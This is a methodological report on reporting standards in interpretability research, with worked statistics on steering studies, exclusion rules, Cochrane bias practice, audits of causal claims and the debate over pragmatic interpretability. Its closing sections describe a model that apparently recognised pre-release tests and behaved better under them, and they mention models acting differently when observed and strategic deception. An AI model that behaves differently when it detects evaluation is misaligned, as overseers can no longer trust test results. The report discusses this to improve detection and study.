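|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cells | 2 | 4 | 2 |
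| Six GREEN cells | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Five models with a GREEN cell | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The last row counts Qwen2.5-7B once instead of twice. Its two cells come from the same trained weights, so the second is weaker evidence about models in general than a cell from a new model would be. A researcher who tested ten more tasks on Qwen2.5-7B could push the share of negative cells towards 100% without learning anything about other models. Pinto fixed the model as the unit of analysis for this reason.

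Counting by model also requires a rule for mixed results. With the RED cells included, OLMo-2-7B has a clear shift in each direction, so the model could count as positive, negative or neither.

A quarantine has to apply in the code as well as in the text. Pinto discloses that some of the project's automatic summaries still include the RED cells. One lists OLMo's +20.419 as a positive result, and another counts Starling among the successfully fitted model families. Pinto bases no general claim on those summaries, but someone who reused the output files easily could.

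### Why the raw doses have no meaningful average

Doses are not comparable across models. The highest dose was 4,096 for Gemma and between 13 and 77 for the others. The average shift is −111.7 over all eight cells and −152.3 over the six GREEN cells, but without Gemma these averages would be −1.1 and −5.6.

The ratio of the two midpoints has no unit. Gemma's shift is about 72 times as large as that of Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, yet the agent needs 62% of the chat dose on one model and 63% on the other. Ratios can be averaged through their logarithms:

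typical ratio = exp(average of log(agent midpoint ÷ chat midpoint))

This gives 0.84 for all eight cells, 0.70 for the GREEN cells, and 0.75 if each model with a GREEN cell counts once. The quarantine changes the apparent reduction in dose from 16% to 30%, and counting models instead of cells changes it to 25%.

Even these averages may not be worth reporting, because the models differ so much. The usual heterogeneity statistic is

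Q = sum over models of (shift − weighted mean shift)² ÷ (standard error)²

If the five models had the same true shift, Q would be about 4, one less than the number of models. Pinto obtained 712.5. Gemma accounts for 93.0% of that, largely because its dose unit is very large. Without Gemma, Q falls to 49.6, but it would be about 3 if the other four models had the same true shift, so they differ too. The study's power calculation is more fragile. When Pinto left out each model in turn, two of the five remaining sets were too small to support the conclusion that the shift depends on the model. The paper uses Q only to show that models differ, and gives no average effect.

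The dose unit also led to a false explanation in a companion document. Across seven cells, the disagreement between two ways of estimating the shift correlated at 0.893 with the gap between the curves' plateaus (p = 0.007). When Pinto expressed the disagreement as a fraction of the estimate, the correlation fell to 0.321 (p = 0.48). Cells with large dose units had large disagreements because every number measured in those units was large.

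Pinto then tried to create a common unit by dividing each model's chat midpoint by the typical size of its activations. The target, set in advance, was that the largest value should be less than 10 times the smallest. On the first five GREEN cells the largest was 2.68 times the smallest, and a report written then would have listed the target as met. Adding Gemma later raised this factor to 21.7, which misses the target but is far better than the factor of 479 between the raw midpoints.

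### An exclusion rule that favours one sign

The ceiling rule rejects positive shifts more readily than negative ones, because a positive shift puts the agent's midpoint above the chat midpoint and therefore closer to the ceiling. Two other admission rules also become harder to satisfy as the dose rises. Pinto calculated how large a shift each of five admitted cells could have shown and still passed. In all five, the limit was tighter for positive shifts, and the paper reports the imbalance as a factor of 7.3. Llama's shift, the only positive one admitted, was 88.5% of the largest that would have passed.

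"One of six" is therefore poor evidence that positive shifts are rare. The rule may have classified OLMo correctly and still leave a biased sample, because models with large positive shifts would tend to fail it even if their measurements were sound.

The single positive result also depends on the fitting rule. Pinto fitted each curve to all the doses and used the ceiling only to judge the midpoints. Two of the project's own advance plans contain a stricter rule, which removes doses at or above the ceiling before fitting. Under that rule, Llama's shift is +1.352, with an interval from −0.034 to 1.587, so its label would change from "clearly positive" to "unclear" and no clearly positive results would remain.

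### The expected number of genuine findings

Exclusion requires a yes-or-no decision about each finding. If each one instead has a probability of being an artefact, a reviewer can add up the probabilities of being genuine. Suppose ten findings have these artefact probabilities:

- four findings at 0.1
- three findings at 0.3
- three findings at 0.7

expected number genuine = 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 6.6

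Counting every finding gives 10, and counting only those more likely genuine than not gives 7. A strict reviewer who accepts only findings labeled 0.1 or lower would report 4.

The 6.6 needs a measure of uncertainty. A finding with artefact probability p adds p × (1 − p) to the variance of the count if the findings are independent:

variance = 4 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.21 + 3 × 0.21 = 1.62

The standard deviation is the square root of this, or 1.3.

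Now suppose the three findings at 0.7 all come from one instrument, so they are either all genuine or all artefacts, and the three at 0.3 are linked in the same way by another instrument. Each finding has the same probability of being an artefact as before, so the expected number of artefacts is still 6.6. But each group now adds either 0 or 3 to the count, so the variance of its contribution is 3² × 0.21 = 1.89 instead of 0.63. The total variance rises to 4.14.

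| | Ten independent findings | Two groups of three with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number genuine | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Probability that at most four are genuine | 5% | 21% |
| Probability that all ten are genuine | 0.6% | 14% |

A reviewer who overlooks faults that findings share would report the right mean with far too much confidence. To account for these faults, the record has to show which findings used the same instrument. The sample record does this in the field that lists what a check shares with the original.

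Since the probabilities are usually guesses, a reviewer should repeat the sum with higher and lower values. For example, if the three findings at 0.3 were at 0.5 instead, the expected number would be 6.0. The method suits counts better than averages. A finding that is 70% likely to be an artefact can reasonably add 0.3 to a count, but weighting its score by 0.3 in an average produces the same kind of compromise as the 0.55 above.

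### What Cochrane recommends

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, asks its reviewers to account for the risk of bias when they synthesise results. They can restrict the analysis to studies at low risk, or present separate results for each level of risk. Cochrane's *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies* encourages reviewers who restrict the main analysis to show how the conclusions might change if they added the high-risk studies. In this report's terms, those reviewers exclude first and then report with and without.

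In its 2012 training slides, Cochrane mentions another option, which is to present every study and discuss the risk of bias in words. The slides list two drawbacks: readers may miss the discussion, and this approach does not address how bias affects the results. Cochrane also acknowledges that any exclusion threshold is arbitrary, because studies range from free of bias to undoubtedly biased with no natural break.

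Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias* (2022) firmly opposes weighting studies by quality score, because different scales lead to different conclusions and there is no empirical basis for deciding how much each item on a scale should count. As Cochrane explains, meta-analyses give more weight to more precise results, and precision concerns random error, which a standard error measures. But no comparable measure shows that a study scoring six out of ten for quality should get 60% of the weight of one scoring ten.

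In *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) judge several areas separately and take the least favourable judgement as the overall one rather than adding up points, so strengths elsewhere cannot compensate for a serious flaw. Reviewers may override the result if they justify it.

The objection to quality scores applies equally to interpretability grades, because nobody has shown that a "Causally suggestive" finding should count half as much as a "Triangulated" one. The probability that a finding is an artefact is more defensible in principle, because researchers could measure it on known cases, but a guessed probability has the same weakness as a quality score.

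In its 2022 slides, Cochrane treats risk of bias as a property of a result rather than of a whole study. The same approach let Pinto quarantine one OLMo cell and keep the other. Cochrane also wants reviewers to consider whether combining the results is appropriate before they calculate an average. When shifts vary as much as they do in the steering study, separate results for each model are more informative than an average.

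Restricting the analysis works less well when there are few findings. *RoB-2 Help Desk*, a page of answers about Cochrane's tool for rating randomised trials, calls restriction sensible only if enough low-risk studies remain. A medical review may start with dozens of trials, but the steering study had five models left after the quarantine. With so few, listing every result is often better than averaging those that remain.

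### Rules chosen after seeing the results

The main objection to excluding suspect results is that a researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the results can manufacture a conclusion. There are 28 ways to drop two of the eight steering cells. Dropping the two positive cells would leave no positive shift and a typical ratio of 0.67, so agents would seem to need a third less steering than chat. Dropping Gemma and the "lower" task on Qwen2.5-7B would give a ratio of 1.01, so agents would seem to need about as much as chat. A researcher could easily find a technical reason for either choice.

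Without the RED cells, the ratio is 0.70, close to the lowest that excluding any two cells could produce, so a sceptic has good reason to ask when Pinto settled on the rule. According to the paper, the criterion for the ceiling was frozen long before anyone compared the two summaries of each cell, and was unrelated to that comparison. The exclusion also weakened the paper's claim that shifts occur in both directions, because it removed the largest positive shift. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same exclusion would help anyone who wanted to claim that agents generally need less steering.

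Researchers can best answer the objection by choosing the rule before seeing the results and reporting whatever it excludes. Readers can then check that the rule was followed and recalculate the total without it. The Help Desk page likewise advises reviewers to make such decisions in the protocol.

Advance registration did constrain Pinto in some cases. The plan registered before the Gemma experiment predicted a positive shift, and the paper reports the result of −886 as a refutation. In another case, a preliminary check blocked a planned experiment on the agent's instructions. The check covered more than one point at which to read the model, and using only the earliest would have allowed part of the experiment to go ahead. Pinto rejected this option because it would have meant choosing the point after seeing which one passed.

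Code can fail to apply a registered rule. One admission rule required steering to change the refusal rate in chat by at least 25 percentage points and to beat random directions, but the program checked only the first requirement. Applying the second now would remove one cell, which has no clear shift. Pinto also searched the project's code for the possible outcomes of all 299 registered decision rules. For two rules in a completed study, the code could not have reported any of the registered outcomes, and the missing code was added only after the data were known. An early version of the search had accepted almost any match and found no problems, so the search needed a positive control too.

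These checks come from the project itself. Pinto is the only author, and an automated AI research loop wrote the registrations, built the instruments and scored the outcomes. Fixing a rule in advance also doesn't make it fair. The ceiling rule, for example, would favour negative shifts no matter when it was written.

Reviewers of published work often cannot choose a rule before seeing the results, but they can apply several reasonable rules and report the total under each. For the steering study, they would report separate counts for all cells, GREEN cells and models, and note that the only clear positive becomes unclear under the stricter treatment of high doses. Clearly negative shifts outnumber clearly positive ones in all of these counts, but how rare positive shifts are depends on the rule.

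## Reporting labelled findings, and what audits of papers show

A report of a single finding should give the finding's label, the source of its confirmation, the score with its baselines and interval, and the smallest effect the experiment would usually have detected. It should also list whatever the researcher excluded, as should a report of a total.

### A minimum report

The earlier example about grammatical number in GPT-2 small shows how little space this takes. (All the entries are invented.)

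| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | IIA 0.48 |
| Difference from random directions | 0.48 − 0.38 = 0.10 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.18) |
| Difference from an untrained copy | 0.48 − 0.33 = 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23) |
| Minimum detectable difference | 0.12 |
| Label | Intervention; passed against both baselines; second method not run |
| Confirmation source | Author's rerun with the same code and new prompts |
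| Excluded | 60 of 1,000 prompts on which the model itself chose the wrong verb; IIA with them included: 0.46 |

The minimum detectable difference is 0.118 (2.8 times the standard error of 0.042), which is larger than the observed difference of 0.10. If the true difference is 0.10, a repeat of the same size has only about a two-in-three chance of reaching significance, so one non-significant repeat would not be enough to overturn the finding.

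### Two sentences rewritten

Null results are easy to overstate. Suppose a researcher steers a model along a direction for moral judgement while it answers 400 requests, and compares its refusal rate with the rate on 400 requests without steering. The rate is 0.02 higher with steering, with a standard error of 0.035. The paper would overstate this result if it said, "Moral judgement and refusal are dissociated in this model."

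The evidence supports a weaker claim: "We found no coupling detectable above 0.10. Steering changed the refusal rate by 0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09)." The 0.10 is the minimum detectable effect, a measure of the experiment's sensitivity. The interval shows which effects are compatible with the result, including a rise of several percentage points. The paper should also report a positive control, because if the vector does not change the model's moral judgements, the experiment cannot test whether those judgements affect refusal.

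A single word can overstate a positive result. "The circuit for indirect object identification performs the task in GPT-2 small" implies that there is only one such circuit and that it works alone. Wang and colleagues' measurements support a narrower claim: "On 15 sentence templates, with the other attention heads replaced by averages and the MLPs left intact, a circuit of 26 heads had an average logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. A simpler circuit came even closer to the full model's value." This version is much longer, but readers can see which experiment to repeat.

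### Do papers state their causal assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether published papers state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which their evidence would support their causal claims. For example, a patching result shows that a component normally carries a signal only if the patch did not activate a dormant pathway. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the patch did activate such a pathway.

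A good score does not test such an assumption. Lin and Liu give four examples:

| Method | Score usually reported | Assumption the score does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The effect did not pass through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Steering with an SAE feature | Change in behaviour | The SAE found the model's own features, and they do not split into simpler ones |
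| Interchange interventions | IIA | The search found a real correspondence, not one created by the optimiser |
| Probing with ablation | Loss of performance | The concept is stored in one place, and the ablation removed all of it |

They call it "validation metric substitution" when a paper offers the score as causal support without stating the assumption. Later work sometimes shows that the assumption was false. For instance, Leask and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SAEs recover a single true set of features.

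Some descriptions of the audit give its size as ten papers and others as thirty, because it had more than one round. In the main round, one coder searched the main text of ten papers. Two coders then independently coded thirty papers, but saw only the title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Finally, one of the authors coded twenty of those thirty, drawn at random within each research area, again from abstracts. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers in the main round by hand, and these came out as follows:

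| Dimension | Results for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| A. Causal claim in the abstract | Explicit, with the basis for it: 0. Explicit, without a basis: 2. Implicit: 8. Association only: 0 |
| B. Assumptions in the main text | Dedicated section: 0. Partial discussion: 6. None: 4 |
| C. Test of an assumption | Test that could fail: 0. Sensitivity analysis only: 3. None: 7 |
| D. Score used in place of an assumption | Yes: 5. Partly: 3. No: 2 |

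Only the paper by Makelov and colleagues and one by Canby and colleagues on the reliability of causal probing kept scores separate from assumptions. Both are mainly about how such scores can be misleading.

Some of the codes seem harsh. One assumption of patching that Lin and Liu list is that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways. Wang and colleagues tested something very close to this by searching for sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model behave differently, and they reported a bad result. Their paper still received "none" on dimension C. Lin and Liu also write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, although the circuit has 26.

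For the larger sample, the coders were given the abstracts of thirty papers, and neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result, but an abstract doesn't show which sections a paper contains, so the coders would probably have recorded zero even if several papers had such a section. As evidence about the papers' main text, the zero is therefore an artefact, and the claim about main texts rests on the smaller sample of ten papers. The zero does support the narrower claim that abstracts seldom mention assumptions, and Lin and Liu defend the method as a check on what readers see first.

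The coders also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On dimension D, the two coders agreed on 77% of papers, but kappa was only 0.43 because they would have agreed on about 60% by chance, given how often each coder used each code. They disagreed on seven papers. The number of papers that used a score in place of an assumption ranges from 19 of 30, taking the milder code in each disagreement, to 26, taking the harsher one. On dimension B, kappa was 0.26. Another coder later recoded the 30 papers, and agreement with the earlier milder codes was 0.08 on B and 0.25 on D.

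Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on B strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to recognise. Unclearly stated assumptions may explain some of the disagreement, but coders also disagree when a rubric is unclear or when the abstract lacks the information they need.

The proposed remedy is for a paper to state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, the paper should give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against the assumption. It should also explain how its conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Papers that make no causal claim need only describe their results in non-causal terms.

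### Does the wording match the method?

Joshi and colleagues compared wording with evidence in their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They placed each method on one of Pearl's rungs, placed the claim's wording on a rung as well, and subtracted:

gap = rung of the wording − rung of the method (or 0 if this is negative)

| Rung | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probing, listing active SAE features | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
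| 2. Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

Of the 185 claims with a usable score, 99 had a gap (53.5%, 95% interval about 44% to 63%). The wording was one rung too high in 76 of these, typically because a paper described a patching result with a word such as "encodes", and two rungs too high in the other 23. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the gaps.

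These claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, but they may still be true. Some researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", and "the circuit" may refer only to the circuit a paper has described. Joshi and colleagues also ignored hedges when assigning rungs, so they counted "may encode" as "encodes". When they reclassified 12 claims whose wording exceeded the evidence only because of such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%. They warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

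They also name two papers whose wording fits the evidence. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) write that SAEs "struggle to reach baseline", and Kramár and colleagues (2026) write that probes "fail to generalise". Both phrases describe how a method performed, without any claim about what the model does internally.

Joshi and colleagues provide authors with a checklist for reporting the quantity measured, the rungs of the method and the claim, whether the method's rung is at least as high as the claim's, the alternatives not ruled out, the settings varied, and the scope of the result. However, the checklist contradicts the audit. The checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim, but the audit classifies "encodes" as counterfactual. If an author followed the checklist and wrote that a layer "encodes" a property found by a probe, the claim would count as two rungs too high under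 the audit. The checklist and the audit also place interchange interventions on different rungs.

### Labels produced by language models

Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding, with human oversight. Joshi and colleagues then gave the same claims and instructions to seven language models from six developers, including Opus 4.5 again. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. The models reached 0.66 on the method's rung, but only 0.56 on both the wording's rung and the gap. All seven models agreed on the method's rung for 69.9% of claims and on the wording's rung for 34.4%.

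The models also differed in how many claims they flagged, from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. The average of the seven is 51%, close to the published figure. But Opus 4.5 flagged 53.5% in the original interactive sessions and 41.9% with a fixed prompt. The procedure alone changed the result by 11.6 percentage points, almost twice as much as reclassifying conventional wording did. Joshi and colleagues call 47% to 54% the robust range, but that range doesn't account for the choice of coder.

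The human check covered 43 claims from 12 of the 50 papers. About seven claims needed correction, and the other 84% did not. Most corrections concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, and two concerned the method. The check is therefore better evidence of whether the records were accurate than of whether the wording had been judged correctly. Joshi and colleagues describe the human role as "setting up" the verification, so it is also unclear how much of the checking people did themselves.

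To correct the published share for coding errors, a researcher would need to know how often the coder flags claims that are well worded and how often it flags claims that are overstated:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

To take two invented examples, if the coder flags 20% of well-worded claims and 80% of overstated ones, the published 53.5% corresponds to a true share of overstated claims of 56%. If the rates are 40% and 90%, the true share is only 27%. The researcher could estimate the real rates by having people code a random subset of the claims without seeing the model's labels. Agreement among models can't replace this step because, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, the models have learned from much of the same literature and may share its habits.

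People would still have to agree on what "encodes" means, and the low kappas in Lin and Liu's audit suggest this would be difficult.

### What the samples allow one to conclude

Neither audit chose its papers at random, so the 53.5% and its interval apply to the whole field only if the selected papers are typical of it. Joshi and colleagues have withheld their list of papers, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the selection was typical. Lin and Liu named their ten papers and published the evidence behind each code, so readers can contest individual entries.

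Hand-picked samples are enough to show that a practice occurs. Some papers from several leading venues describe interventions in counterfactual language, and some well-known papers have no section on assumptions.

Comparisons within one audit are also more reliable than its overall percentages. A coder who is too strict will inflate the rates for abstracts and main texts alike, so the similarity between 53.3% and 52.9% is more credible than either number. Comparisons between kinds of paper are less reliable, because each kind may have been selected differently. In Joshi and colleagues' sample, the average share of claims with a gap was 64% for 16 papers on circuit discovery and 35% for seven on applied work. Lin and Liu found score substitution in all six SAE papers but in only two of seven on activation patching. Both differences are worth testing on a random sample, with coders who read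 the full text.

### A checklist for feature attribution

A more detailed reporting proposal exists for methods that divide a prediction among the parts of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, begin from the fact that such methods often disagree. In one comparison of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Many of the disagreements arise because the methods calculate different quantities, so the checklist asks authors to specify the quantity:

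| Part | Items to report |
|---|---|
| Question | R1: the model and the output explained. R2: what counts as a feature, and how the result is displayed. R3: the baseline |
| Method | R4: how the method represents a missing feature. R5: the path or sampling scheme. R6: which mathematical properties hold. R7: approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty |
| Evidence | R8: a check on a randomised model or randomised data. R9: measures of faithfulness and stability. R10: known failure modes that may apply |

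The choice reported under item R4 can change the result substantially. SHAP calculates what a model would predict from only some of its features. Suppose a model's output equals its first feature, and the second feature always has the same value as the first. Both average 0 and are 1 for the input in question. If the method replaces a missing feature with its average, the first feature receives an attribution of 1 and the second 0. If it infers the missing feature from the known one, each receives 0.5. Both results are correct answers to different questions, so "the SHAP value of feature 2" is undefined until the author chooses how to fill in missing features.

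Sarpong and Commey include two completed examples to show that the checklist fits into a paragraph. The first is for an explanation of a credit-risk model with 14 features. They warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the method may understate their joint effect. The second is for integrated gradients applied to an image classifier, with a blurred image as the baseline and 200 steps along the path. The integration error was below 1% relative to a 2,000-step run.

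The examples also show gaps in the checklist. The image example reports a faithfulness score of 0.74, and the credit example reports an error of 0.012, but neither gives the score for a random ranking of the features. Without that null baseline, readers can't tell whether the numbers are good. The credit example also omits a measure of stability. The title of R9 calls for faithfulness "or" stability, but its text calls for both. No item covers who has confirmed the result.

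Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an adopted standard. They exclude mechanistic interpretability from its scope, but several items carry over easily. For a patching experiment, R3 would be the source of the replacement activations, R4 the type of ablation, and R8 the same experiment on an untrained model.

### Reporting standards or practical tests

Supporters of stricter reporting hope that developers will come to use interpretability when they evaluate models. A benchmark measures what a model does, while a sound account of the model's mechanism could explain a failure, reveal a faulty process behind a correct answer, or predict a weakness before it causes harm. Developers can rely on such accounts only if the claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, so authors need to report what would refute a claim, how to repeat the measurement, and what the claim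 predicts in a new case.

Lin and Liu cite econometrics as a precedent. Economists still argue about causes, but they expect a paper to state the assumptions behind its causal claims, so critics can challenge a specific assumption. Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill the required section with boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that it has substance.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would instead judge its work by success on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a goal for future ones. Examples include finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

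The team bases its main argument on its own work with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity, but better reconstruction scores did not show what SAEs could be used for. The team learned more from testing a prediction that probes built on SAE features would generalise better to unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false. Reporting the reconstruction scores more thoroughly would not have helped, because they did not measure whether SAEs were useful.

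*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for trying simple methods before complex ones, using a case from Anthropic as its leading example of success. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

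Steering that works in practice still needs controls, such as random vectors of the same length, because it can disturb a model in several ways. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that ruling out side effects is a central difficulty. It also warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

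Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. To judge that, a researcher needs the assumptions and alternatives that authors would state under the reporting proposals. The DeepMind team also accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, which narrows the disagreement. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Reporting such a prediction and its result satisfies both sides.

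Others object to the focus on near-term results. A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have named the practical benefits of their theories in advance. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts Nanda's position with Leo Gao's. Gao defends a long-term search for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to carry over to new models. The same piece argues that the dispute persists because the field has not agreed on what would count as success.

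Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, would start from behaviour instead. The two philosophers are sceptical of using interpretability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones might be tracking what experts widely believe. It also cannot distinguish whether a model believes something or merely accepts it for practical purposes. Philosophers separate belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances, since acceptance varies with what is at stake while belief responds to evidence.

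Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with each other, and researchers mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. The researchers did not realise that prey produce narrow signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the prompt, the available tools, the conversation history, and the model's training or standing instructions.

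Behaviour alone can also mislead, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly aligned. Friedman and Duede recognise that models may act differently when they detect that they are being observed, and they want to keep mechanistic tools and combine them with behavioural tests. For example, a researcher could raise the practical stakes of a question without changing the evidence, then check whether the model's answer and the probe's reading change together.
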